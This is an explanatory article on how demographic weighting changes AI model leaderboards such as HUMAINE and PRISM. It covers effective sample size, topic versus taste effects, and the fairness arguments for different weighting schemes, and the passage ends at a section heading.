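Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. This means it led in 95.6% of the many plausible sets of model strengths that the fit produced. All of these sets weight demographic groups by the same population shares, so the probability reflects uncertainty in the strengths but not in the weights. DeepSeek's V3 ranked second, followed by Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3, which were too close together for their order to mean much.

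Preferences differed most by age. Magistral Medium ranked first among the youngest Americans but fifth among the oldest, and in Britain it fell further, from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher among older people and led the older groups in both countries.

Petrova and colleagues summarise the disagreement by comparing each model's rank within a group to its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. A difference of 2.8 places among 28 models is substantial, but ranks exaggerate disagreement where models are close in strength, because a tiny change in strength can move a model past several others. It is also uncertain whether political groups disagree more than ethnic groups. In the September 2025 post, when the leaderboard had 27 models and 21,352 sets of answers, Prolific described disagreement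 between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low. The paper, with one more model and about 2,600 more sets of answers, reports more disagreement between political groups than between ethnic groups.

Prolific also wrote in that post that the demographic differences were not large enough to alter the top of the ranking fundamentally. This is consistent with Magistral's fall from first to tenth, because Magistral's best result came from one age band in one country, while Gemini led among the older bands that make up most of the adult population. The census weights also keep each age band near the equal share it has in the baseline. Magistral would come first only if the weights leaned heavily towards the young, as the developer of an app for students might reasonably choose.

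Further down the leaderboard, Magistral and the two Grok models were almost level, so a modest change in the weight of younger voters might have reordered them. Outsiders can test this by refitting the ranking under different weights, because Petrova and colleagues released the votes. Khalaf and colleagues have already reanalysed the votes with a rule designed to protect the worst-served group.

Rankings also depended on the question asked. Magistral ranked second for the flow of conversation, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust, a spread about as wide as the one between young Americans and older Britons. Petrova and colleagues rank Gemini first on every question in their results, but they say in their discussion that DeepSeek V3 led on communication style.

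Older people called more ties on task performance as well as on the overall question. The share of ties on task performance rose from 32% among people aged 18 to 34 to 39% among those aged 55 and over, while on communication style it stayed between 17% and 20% at all ages. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people call fewer ties because they have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do. The statistical model uses one tie setting per question for everybody, so it can't represent a group that simply calls more ties, and may partly treat this habit as weaker preferences between AI models.

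People rated the models as tied on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time. Ordinary conversations about football or dinner rarely test a model's ethics, so a ranking in this category depends on the minority of comparisons in which people saw a difference.

### Later rounds of voting

A few weeks after Google released Gemini 3, VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken the original winner to rank first, and that it performed consistently across all 22 groups. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, told VentureBeat that left-leaning, right-leaning, American and British samples each gave "a slightly different leaderboard", and that age made the most difference.

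By June 2026 the leaderboard covered 51 models and 23,707 people. Google held the top three places and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was fourth. Below the top four, Prolific found a steady difference between American and British voters. DeepSeek's models and the best Qwen model ranked three or four places higher in the United States than in Britain, on average across demographic groups, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three or four places higher in Britain. Prolific attributes this to style, saying that American voters lean towards models that are strong on substance and British voters towards models with a more appealing manner.

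In the same report, age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judge, which appears to undercut the case for reweighting. Prolific's answer is that demographics predict little about one person but still show up in averages over thousands. For example, if 52% of Americans and 48% of Britons prefer model X to model Y, knowing a voter's country hardly helps to predict the vote, yet X ranks above Y in the US and below it in Britain. Much of the evidence behind the 1% figure concerns the manner of judging, such as whether a person's answers to the five questions agree or how much they write in the comments, and doesn't measure how well demographics predict which model someone will choose.

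The July 2026 results cover 54 models. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models entered the ranking: Terra in 27th place, Luna in 36th and Sol in 38th. More than 2,000 people had tested them within a day of their release. The top of the ranking did not change, and Google's three leading models and Claude Fable 5 remained well ahead of the new models.

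The groups did disagree about the middle of the table. Terra's average rank was 24th across the American groups and 27th across the British ones. Every American group placed it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Early figures suggested that three American groups, most strongly people aged 18 to 34, also preferred it to OpenAI's older GPT-5.5, which was eight places higher overall. Over the whole population, Terra's predicted win rate was 52% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 49% against Kimi K2.6, so a difference of two or three points in one group can change the order.

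Bhatia warns that these are first-day results with wide margins of error. Each new model had about 1,100 comparisons, enough to place it in a tier but not to determine its exact rank. If those comparisons were split evenly among three age bands in each of two countries, each band would have about 180, and a raw win rate from 180 votes is uncertain by seven percentage points either way. At this stage, a group's ranking of a new model depends much more on partial pooling than on the group's own votes.

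### What reweighting costs in precision

In the earlier example of 800 younger and 200 older voters, matching the population gave the older voters 70% of the weight. Although there are still 1,000 votes, the result depends mainly on those 200 people, so it is about as uncertain as an unweighted vote of a few hundred people.

Effective sample size puts a number on the loss. If every vote is equally variable, the variance of a weighted average is the variance of one vote multiplied by (sum of w²)/(sum of w)², where w is the weight of each vote. For n equally weighted votes that multiplier is 1/n. The number of equal votes that would give the same precision is therefore

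n_eff = (sum of w)²/(sum of w²)

In the example, each younger vote counts as 0.375 of a vote and each older one as 3.5, so the weights sum to 1,000. Their squares sum to 800 × 0.1406 + 200 × 12.25 = 2,562.5. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/2,562.5, or about 390. Reweighting reduces precision as much as losing 610 votes would, and the margin of error on a close result grows from about 3 percentage points to 5. With the same age mix, it would take about 2,560 votes to match the precision of 1,000 equally weighted ones. Recruiting 300 younger and 700 older people would give that precision with only 1,000 votes.

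Recruiting equal numbers from every group, as HUMAINE tries to do, improves the estimates for small groups but makes the population estimate less precise. The loss is greater when the groups' population shares are more unequal. Suppose an analyst simply reweights 1,000 votes using the same invented shares as before. If the votes are split equally among three age bands and reweighted to 30%, 32% and 38%, the population estimate is about as precise as one from 990 unweighted votes. If they are split equally among four ethnic groups and reweighted so that one has 80% and the others share the rest, it is about as precise as one from 383 unweighted votes.

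These figures are only a guide to HUMAINE, which weights the fitted adjustments instead of the votes. If the votes show little difference between ethnic groups, partial pooling shrinks the groups' adjustments to almost nothing. Votes from all the groups then help to estimate the shared baseline, so the overall result keeps most of its precision. The risk is that partial pooling also removes a real difference from the population result if that difference is too small or based on too few votes.

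Repeat voting reduces precision further, and neither calculation accounts for it. By June 2026, 23,707 people had cast 50,769 votes that picked a winner, and 2,386 of those people had made five or more comparisons. The formula for the lead has no term for the individual voter, so it treats five votes from one person like votes from five people of the same age, ethnicity and politics. If one person's votes tend to be similar, the published margins of error are somewhat too narrow.

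### Combinations of attributes

Adding the adjustments together assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on a Democrat as on a Republican. It also means the analyst needs only the population's age, ethnic and political shares, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A fuller method would need the share of every combination, such as Asian Labour supporters aged 35 to 54. The American scheme has 36 such combinations and the British one has 60.

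The additive assumption can hide a winner. Suppose model A leads B by 0.20 among younger Democrats and older Republicans, and trails by 0.20 among older Democrats and younger Republicans. With equal numbers from all four groups, A and B tie in each age group, in each party and overall. An additive model estimates no effect of age or party, so it predicts a tie for any population. Now suppose the real population is 35% younger Democrats, 35% older Republicans and 15% each of the other two groups. A's true margin is 0.70 × 0.20 - 0.30 × 0.20 = +0.08. Reweighting by age and party separately would still give a tie, because this population, like the sample, is half young and half Democratic.

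Petrova and colleagues used tie rates to test whether real groups behave like this. For each pair of attributes, they predicted the tie rate of every combination by adding the two attributes' separate effects, then measured how much of the variation the predictions did not explain.

| Pair of attributes | Variation missed, US | Variation missed, UK |
|---|---|---|
| Age and politics | 7.0% | 35.2% |
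| Age and ethnicity | 41.3% | 28.9% |
| Politics and ethnicity | 40.7% | 49.7% |

Despite these percentages, the largest miss for any combination in the United States was 2.0 percentage points, because the tie rates didn't vary much to begin with. The largest in Britain was 8.5 points, for a combination of politics and ethnicity. Some of those combinations had very little data, with only 26 comparisons from Black supporters of Reform UK. A tie rate of 10% measured on 26 comparisons has a standard error of about 6 points, so a miss of that size could be due to chance.

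A bigger weakness is that tie rates measure how often people choose a model, not which one they choose. Two groups could call ties equally often and prefer opposite models, so the test can't establish whether the additive model gets the ranking wrong for particular demographic combinations. Petrova and colleagues kept the simpler version partly because there was too little data. When they split people by age, ethnicity and politics together, the median combination had 105 comparisons across all 28 models.

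### People outside the sample

Petrova and colleagues note that gender, education and social class are not in their model, so their weights can't correct for them. If graduates prefer different models and sign up for online studies more often, they will have too much influence within every age band, and reweighting by age won't fix that. The weights also can't correct for differences between people who take part in studies and people who don't. The participants aged 55 and over all do paid studies on a website. Counting each of their votes several times makes them stand for older adults in general, including those who have never used a chatbot, and we can't tell from the votes whether they are a good substitute.

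The published study also covers only the United States and Britain, which Petrova and colleagues attribute to budget and the availability of census data. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* mentions a wider pool that includes participants from the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and North Africa, but the 22 strata remain American and British. These two countries share a language and much of their popular culture, yet their rankings show differences of three to four places, which suggests that a ranking weighted to either census would be a poor guide to Indonesia or Brazil. Better sampling also can't settle whether a census is the right target even within the country it describes.

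## Why groups rank models differently, and how far their members agree

HUMAINE's age groups ranked the models differently, but its participants chose their own topics, and the formula that Petrova and colleagues fitted to the votes has no term for topic. The age groups may have judged the same kinds of answer differently, or asked about different topics that suited different models, or both. Changing the group weights changes how much each group's standards count in the first case, and how much its topics count in the second.

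### Topics and tastes

In the first invented vote between models A and B, people under 35 preferred A and older people preferred B. That result could have come from people with identical tastes. Suppose the 1,000 votes divide like this:

| Type of request | A's wins, under 35 | A's wins, 35 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 384 of 480 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Everything else | 96 of 320 (30%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
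| All votes | 480 of 800 (60%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

Both age groups prefer A for coding and B for everything else. The 25-point gap exists only because 60% of the younger group's votes concern code, compared with 10% of the older group's. If coding made up half of each group's votes, A would win 55% of the votes in both groups, and no set of age weights could change the winner.

Reweighting by age changes the winner in this example by changing the mix of topics. Coding makes up 60% of younger people's votes and 10% of older people's, and model A wins 80% of coding votes and 30% of the rest, whatever the voter's age. Coding accounts for half of the raw votes, so A wins 55% of them. Giving older people 70% of the weight cuts coding's share to 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 10% = 25%, and A's win rate falls to 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 30% = 42.5%.

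Real votes usually mix the two causes. If q_1t is the share of group 1's votes on topic t, and p_1t is A's win rate in those votes, the gap between groups 1 and 2 is the sum of two parts:

topic part = sum over topics of (q_1t - q_2t) × (p_1t + p_2t)/2

taste part = sum over topics of (p_1t - p_2t) × (q_1t + q_2t)/2

In the table, the topic part is 0.50 × 80% - 0.50 × 30% = 25 points and the taste part is zero. The accuracy of this split depends on the topic labels. If "health" covers younger people's questions about fitness and older people's questions about medication, the calculation will count some of the difference in topics as a difference in taste.

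Whether to remove the topic part depends on what the ranking is for. A company choosing a coding tool should remove it, but someone choosing a single assistant to answer everything a country's adults ask should keep it, because that assistant will have to handle older people's requests too.

On SEAL Showdown, people compared versions of the same Claude models that did and didn't reason at length before answering. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the reasoning versions did better on difficult requests but had little advantage on easier ones. A group that asks hard questions would therefore appear to favour reasoning models, even if its members judged answers the same way as everyone else. Scale AI describes its users (median age 31, 89% with a degree) and their requests (12% coding) separately, so readers can't work out which groups asked the hard questions.

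In a long conversation, the answers themselves may also differ between groups. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) describes a test in which three models read people's earlier conversations and then gave advice on matters such as salaries. The advice differed most by the people's region and ethnicity, but these differences were much smaller than the difference between advice given with and without an earlier conversation.

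### What PRISM's participants asked

PRISM links each rating to the person's background and the text of the conversation, so researchers can study topics and tastes separately. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023. They matched samples of 300 people in the United States and 300 in Britain to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere.

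Participants first described themselves and how they wanted AI to behave. Most then held about six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings.

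The 21 models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and small open models such as Zephyr 7B, all limited to about 50 words per answer. These models are now out of date, so PRISM's rankings are only of historical interest. Its evidence about people is less dated. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants after two years, and 92% agreed that their original description of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

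To see whether background affects what people ask, the PRISM researchers used software to sort the opening messages into 22 topics, which left 30% unsorted. For each topic, they fitted a regression that used a person's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion to predict whether a conversation would be about it, controlling for the type of conversation. About 11% of the coefficients were statistically significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and Black participants discussed climate change less than white participants did. People from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

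Background somewhat influenced the topics people chose, but people from different backgrounds also asked the same things. Kirk and colleagues found 273 clusters of nearly identical opening messages, and 84% of the clusters were at least as demographically mixed as a random selection of participants. Fourteen people asked whether God exists, seven of them religious and seven not.

In 40 cases, at least two people rated exactly the same answer to the same message. Their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average, a gap that differences in topic can't explain. One model answered "yes" to the question about God and received scores of 71, 17 and 17. When one person received the same answer twice, from two related models, the two scores differed by only 5.8 points on average.

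The comparison is limited because many of the 40 cases are greetings, 26 have only two raters, and some people may score everything more generously. The duplicate answers also appeared side by side, so the 5.8 points measure how consistently people place a slider, and the same person might well give a different score on another day. Forty cases are too few to establish whether people from the same group agree with each other more than with outsiders.

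### Rankings by region

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, with each person contributing equally to the three types of conversation. They imagined a visitor who starts at one model, then repeatedly picks a rival at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the rival's win rate against the current model. A model's score is the share of time the visitor spends there in the long run. They counted two answers as tied if their ratings were within five points of each other.

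Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

Chance could account for much of the regional movement. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the scores of the top ten models were close enough for their order to change from sample to sample. With 100 people, each pair of models was compared only about 14 times, and a win rate based on 14 votes has a standard error of 13 percentage points. About 900 participants were spread across all the countries outside the United States and Britain, so no region had a large sample. Topics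 can also differ even when everyone has the same mix of conversation types, since an American and a Kenyan may choose different controversies.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between datasets. OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than in votes from Chatbot Arena, and some small open models ranked higher. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the participants or their incentives could be responsible. They also tested whether visible features of an answer, such as length, lists and refusals, could explain the ratings. Refusals lowered a model's rating by about nine points, but all the features together explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

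### When one group chooses for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small panel picks one model for a whole population. They drew seven kinds of panel from their American participants. Four kinds had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched sample. The others had 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Each panel chose the model with its highest average rating. The researchers then calculated how highly four populations rated the chosen model: everyone, people who were not men, people who were not white, and people under 45. They repeated the draws many times and found similar results when they ran the same test for Britain.

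Small panels were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly. Panels drawn from one group tended to choose models that suited people outside the group less well. For the American sample as a whole, panels of 100 men did worse than panels of 100 people drawn from everyone, in the sense that they were less likely to reach some levels of satisfaction and no more likely to reach any other.

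Panels of 100 white people produced a more awkward result. They did better than representative panels for the population on average, but worse for people who were not white. An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose 70% of the population is white, and the groups give two models these average ratings:

| Model | White people | Other people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 55 | 65.5 |
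| B | 66 | 63 | 65.1 |

A white panel sees a four-point lead for A and usually chooses it. A representative panel sees a lead of only 0.4 points, so it often chooses B by chance. Judged by the overall average alone, the white panel is better because it more reliably picks the model with the higher average. But whenever it picks A, everyone else gets a model they rate eight points lower than B.

Like the regional rankings, the experiment can't show on its own why a panel might choose badly for outsiders. Kirk and colleagues point out that the panel's members might have different tastes, or they might have held different conversations and chosen a model that was good at those. The experiment also used ratings of finished models, and training a model on one group's feedback could have larger or smaller effects.

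No model was American participants' top choice in more than 45% of the conversations where it appeared. Participants usually chose among four models, so a model picked at random would have been the top choice about 25% of the time. A model can be a clear Condorcet winner without being most people's favourite. If the other three models were equally strong and choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to four options, a model with 45% of first choices would win 71% of its head-to-head votes.

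### Disagreement within groups

A difference between groups can decide the winner even when members of the same group disagree with each other almost as often as they disagree with outsiders. In the invented vote, 60% of younger people and 35% of older people prefer A. Two people from different age groups will disagree 53% of the time, compared with 48% for two younger people and 45.5% for two older people. If the groups are equal in size, age explains only about 6% of the variation in votes.

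Studies that try to predict individual judgements find even weaker effects for most demographic attributes. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They trained a language model to predict each rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education. They also tried giving it an ID number for each rater.

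When the test included raters the model had already seen, demographics helped a little and the identification number helped much more. When all the raters were new, demographics added almost nothing. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the earlier gain mainly to raters whose combination of attributes was unique, which let the model identify them individually. Demographics helped little for raters with common combinations. All the raters were American. The attributes did not include politics or religion, so the result doesn't rule out stronger effects for those.

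*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of information for predicting a person's ratings: demographics, a sample of the person's past ratings, and a short description of the person's values that a language model had inferred from those ratings. Past ratings predicted new ones best, followed by the value descriptions. Demographics usually added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology were highly informative. The researchers also tested PRISM data, but had too few ratings for a firm result.

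The comparison somewhat favored the value descriptions, because they came from the same kind of ratings the researchers were trying to predict. Even so, Sorensen and colleagues found that people fall into groups. In data on the safety of chatbot conversations, sorting raters into two clusters by their values kept 60% of the useful information in their past ratings. Those clusters predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size.

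Some of the variation that demographics fail to explain comes from people answering inconsistently. In PRISM-X, participants rated four models and then ranked them in the same session, and the highest-rated model was also ranked first only 69% of the time. No description of a person could predict their choices much better than their own answers do. When GPT-4o was given the conversations along with a participant's demographics and stated values, it identified the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, against 25% by chance.

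Background appears to matter far more in surveys of values. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to ten AI models and measured how closely each of 50,116 respondents agreed with each model. Country and 15 personal attributes, including religion, education and income, together explained 28% to 43% of the variation in agreement, depending on the model.

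Averaging explains part of the contrast with the weaker results. Each person's agreement score combines dozens of answers, which cancels much of what is peculiar to any single answer. Suppose demographics explain 2% of the variation in a single answer, always pushing in the same direction, and the rest varies independently. Demographics would then explain about half of the variation in an average of 50 answers. The 28% to 43% also can't be applied to votes, because agreeing with a model's survey answers is different from preferring its reply to a request.

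How much country matters depends on the questions. Across the full set, country alone explained about as much as all 15 personal attributes combined, but for most models it explained far less on the 21 questions about abstract personal values. *DVMap* (2026), which uses the World Values Survey, reports that religion, income or occupation predicts some values better than country does.

Votes may also understate disagreement because the models' answers are too similar. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They offered answers chosen to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and found wide disagreement within every country. The answers that 21 AI models gave in English were much more alike and matched only 41% of people's preferences.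 On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one 15% of the time. Someone who wants a reply that draws on faith can't vote for one if both models give secular replies, so a religious group may seem to agree with everyone else.

### Demographic groups as proxies for values

If values drive people's choices and demographics predict them poorly, weighting by age or ethnicity may balance the vote on the wrong trait. In *Your Mileage May Vary*, Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) tested one trait that people in different demographic groups can share. They analysed more than 1,300 comparisons in which about 200 people judged AI advice on prepared personal dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money. Participants did not choose the topics, so differences in what they would have asked can't explain the results.

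The participants also completed a questionnaire on empathy. Llama 3 70B ranked fifth overall but in the top two among people with high empathy, while Qwen1.5-110B ranked in the top two among those with low empathy. Women scored higher than men on average, but the groups overlapped heavily. On understanding other people's feelings, women averaged 3.00 and men 2.87, with a standard deviation of 0.43 in each group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man only about 58% of the time, so balancing a sample by gender would do little to balance it by empathy.

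The study's national comparison is much weaker. Qwen1.5-110B's rank differed by up to seven places between British and American participants, but only 26 participants were American. If they voted as often as the others, each model's American rank rests on about 20 votes. Wang and colleagues also explain the rankings as if the British were more empathic, although their own scores show the opposite.

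Grouping people by their stated values wouldn't guarantee agreement either. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines the 1,500 descriptions of ideal AI behaviour that PRISM's participants wrote. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Participants were writing a few sentences from memory, so leaving a value out doesn't mean they rejected it. Among those who asked for truthfulness, some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views, so people who share that value could still disagree about which answer is more truthful.

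Demographic groups have a practical advantage over value clusters because people outside the company can check them. A developer can compare the ages of its voters with a census, and a critic can repeat the calculation, but nobody publishes a census of value clusters. Clusters built from votes also depend on the models, requests and software that produced them, so a developer could try several versions and keep the one that favours its own model. Developers can also choose demographic attributes that favour their models, but others can test different attributes if the records are public.

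Demographic attributes also matter to fairness, apart from their use in prediction. People claim unfair treatment as members of an ethnic or religious group, or as older or poorer people, and discrimination law in many countries covers several of these attributes. Kirk and colleagues could find the harm to people who were not white only because PRISM recorded ethnicity. In the European data, Wightman and colleagues found that people with higher incomes and more education agreed more with the AI models, while Muslims agreed least of any demographic group they examined. The gaps were small, at most about 0.05 within any one attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, but better-off people agreed more with the models on several measures of social class.

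These are good reasons to record demographics and publish results for each group. They are weaker reasons to weight votes by group, because giving a group more weight helps the model that most of its members prefer. In the invented vote, giving the younger group more weight makes B less likely to win, even though 40% of younger people prefer B. Dividing people into smaller groups can reveal some of this disagreement, but each group then has fewer votes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting the size of each group and checking where groups agree as well as where they differ, because inventing differences reinforces stereotypes.

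How well demographics predict values also depends on the subject. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) found that demographic groups in Singapore disagreed about three times as much on religious questions as on ethical ones, with average divergence scores of 0.318 and 0.109. Together with the strong effect of party on American political opinions, this suggests that weights for religion or party would matter most in a ranking built on arguments about religion and government, and probably much less in one built on requests for code.

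## Which weights to choose, and the arguments for each

An analyst who knows each voter's group can weight the groups in any way, so somebody has to choose the weights. In the first invented vote, people under 35 preferred model A by a margin of 0.20 and older people preferred model B by 0.30, so A wins if the younger group has more than 60% of the weight. The table applies eight weighting schemes to that vote, with both margins held fixed and an invented fact added where a scheme needs one.

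| Scheme | Fact that sets the weights | Weight of under-35s | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote equal | Younger people cast 800 of 1,000 votes | 0.80 | A |
| Every person equal | The voters are 200 younger and 100 older people | 0.67 | A |
| Every group equal | There are two groups | 0.50 | B |
| Population shares | 30% of adults are under 35 | 0.30 | B |
| User shares | 65% of the product's users are under 35 | 0.65 | A |
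| How much the choice affects people | It affects each older user twice as much | 0.48 | B |
| Expertise | Only qualified raters count, and 70% are under 35 | 0.70 | A |
| Extra weight for a disadvantaged group | Each older adult counts double | 0.18 | B |

Each model wins four times, and every one of these schemes has serious defenders or is already in use.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

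Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers can't avoid the choice by letting society decide, because society has no single collective view for an AI system to discover. The designers first have to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement), and how to combine their views (aggregation).

In a pooled vote, the rules on who may take part determine standing, meaning whose preferences count. The pairwise vote measures those preferences, and group weights are part of the aggregation that combines them. Standing and aggregation overlap, since a group with a weight of zero has no standing. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. They have no say in a leaderboard that recruits only adults.

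The way preferences are measured can also change the result. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from this person's driving would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save energy. Similarly, someone might vote for the more flattering of two answers but tell a survey that chatbots should be blunt, and no choice of group weights would fix that mismatch.

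Designers also can't hand these decisions to the voting process, because a vote on who gets to vote needs an initial set of voters. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that designers impose their own views less when they consult the public, but always impose them to some extent.

### Counting votes or counting people

The argument for counting every vote equally is that each vote is an observation of which answer was better, so discarding votes loses information. Arena counts votes this way. Equal counting suits a company that wants to predict future comparisons on its own site, because the people who vote most will also make many of those comparisons.

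Baum calls this principle "vote early and often" and blames it for the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. A persistent minority taught Tay to post obscenities that many other people didn't want. One possible argument for giving frequent voters more weight is that they are often frequent users, so the result affects them more. That's plausible for a programmer who works with a model all day, but people also vote often because they are bored or want to promote a favourite, and a tally of votes doesn't show why people voted.

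An analyst can count every person equally by dividing each vote by the number of votes that person cast. This suits a public ranking, because readers will take it as showing what people prefer. According to *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*, political theorists widely regard equal weight for each person's opinion as the defining feature of democracy.

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, has a related condition called anonymity. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe it as the requirement that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Reweighting by age breaks this condition. When the invented vote is weighted to match the population, an older person's ballot counts for more than a younger person's, so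 swapping their ballots would change the total. The unequal weights are meant to give equal influence to everyone in the population, most of whom didn't vote.

Counting people also requires knowing which accounts belong to different people. Conitzer and colleagues stress a property called false-name-proofness, meaning that nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts. Without identity checks, someone with 20 accounts counts as 20 people. Checks such as Scale AI's reduce the problem but may put off people who don't want to give personal details to rate a chatbot.

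### Equal weight for every group

Under one person, one vote, a large group can outvote a small one every time. Baum, who calls this the "tyranny of the majority", points to the United States Senate, where each state has two seats regardless of population. The founders agreed to this in 1787 to protect the small states. Equal group weights apply the same idea to demographic groups. They also suit research on how groups differ, which is why HUMAINE tries to recruit similar numbers from each stratum.

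If groups are weighted equally, individuals no longer count equally. When one group has 80% of the population and another has 20%, each member of the smaller group has four times the influence of each member of the larger one. The argument for equal group weights is that members of a permanent minority may otherwise never win. This is more convincing for ethnic or religious minorities than for age bands, since most people pass through all the age bands.

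A more serious problem is that the result depends on where the group boundaries fall. With two equally weighted age groups, the pooled margin in the invented vote is (0.20 - 0.30)/2 = -0.05, and B wins. If the younger group is split into ages 18 to 24 and 25 to 34, with A still ahead by 0.20 in each, the pooled margin becomes (0.20 + 0.20 - 0.30)/3 = +0.03, and A wins. The split gives younger people twice as much influence as older people, even though nobody has changed their vote. Splitting the older group as well would make B the winner again.

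When K groups have equal weights, splitting one in two raises its share of the total weight from 1/K to 2/(K + 1). HUMAINE's British strata, for example, include supporters of five parties. Equal weights would give Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens 60% of the influence and the Conservatives and Reform UK 40%, regardless of how many supporters each party has. Merging the Liberal Democrats and Greens into one group of smaller parties would make the split 50-50.

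Baum compares the problem to gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw electoral districts to help their own party. More generally, different boundaries produce different statistics from the same data, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem.

Population weights are much less vulnerable to how groups are split. If the younger group is 30% of adults and is split into parts of 12% and 18%, the parts together contribute 0.12 × 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.06, the same as the whole group's 0.30 × 0.20. A split can still change the result if the sample had the wrong mix of people inside the group, but then it corrects that mix.

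Some theorists defend weights between equality and population shares. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) consider groups of different sizes that each send one delegate to a council. They look for the weights that give every individual the same influence before anyone's preferences are known. If people's preferences are independent, the weights should be proportional to the square root of group size, so a group four times as large gets twice the weight. As preferences divide more along group lines, the weights should quickly become proportional to group size itself.

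The square-root rule probably has little use for model rankings. It suits votes cast by delegates, where a group's delegate votes the same way whether the group's majority is narrow or wide. A pooled margin reflects the size of each group's majority, so each member's influence is the group's weight divided by its size, and equal influence requires weights proportional to population. The square root would matter only if each group first picked a winning model and then cast all its weight for it.

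### Populations and users

Weighting each group by its share of the population extends equal treatment to people who didn't vote. Conitzer and colleagues start from the stakeholder population, meaning everyone an AI system will affect, and suggest choosing a smaller set of people whose feedback would lead to roughly the same system as feedback from everyone. That makes population shares a natural choice for a ranking that guides a government, or for training a model that a whole country will use.

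The weights could match the population of a country or of the world. Americans are about 4% of the world's people and Indians about 18%, so if a ranking based on American votes were reweighted to match the world, it would depend mainly on people who were never sampled. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, also asks whether a global vote should represent individuals or states. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had equal weight, India's share would fall from about 18% to 0.5%, while Iceland's would rise about a hundredfold.

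A company choosing a model for its own product has a good reason to weight groups by their share of its users instead, since those users are the people the choice will affect. The main objection is that the company's earlier choices partly determine who uses the product today. If 65% of users are under 35, user weights select A. If that drives away a fifth of the older users, the younger share rises to 70%, and the case for A looks stronger at the next vote. A company can limit this effect by weighting to the users it wants to have, or by surveying people who left.

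Weighting by users also leaves out non-users whom the product affects. Baum again uses the example of self-driving cars. One study found that per-mile energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed, and passengers who choose to go faster impose the pollution on other people. Similarly, a chatbot that drafts a landlord's letters affects tenants who may never use it.

How much the choice of weights matters depends partly on whether people can switch to another model. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey distinguish voice, a formal say in a decision, from exit, the option of going elsewhere. They accept that exit can be a fair substitute for voice in large anonymous groups if the decision doesn't have to reflect people's interests in much detail, as with consumers in a working market. People who dislike a commercial chatbot can try another,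 but people who have to claim a benefit through a government chatbot can't, so the weights used to choose the government's model need a stronger defence.

### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

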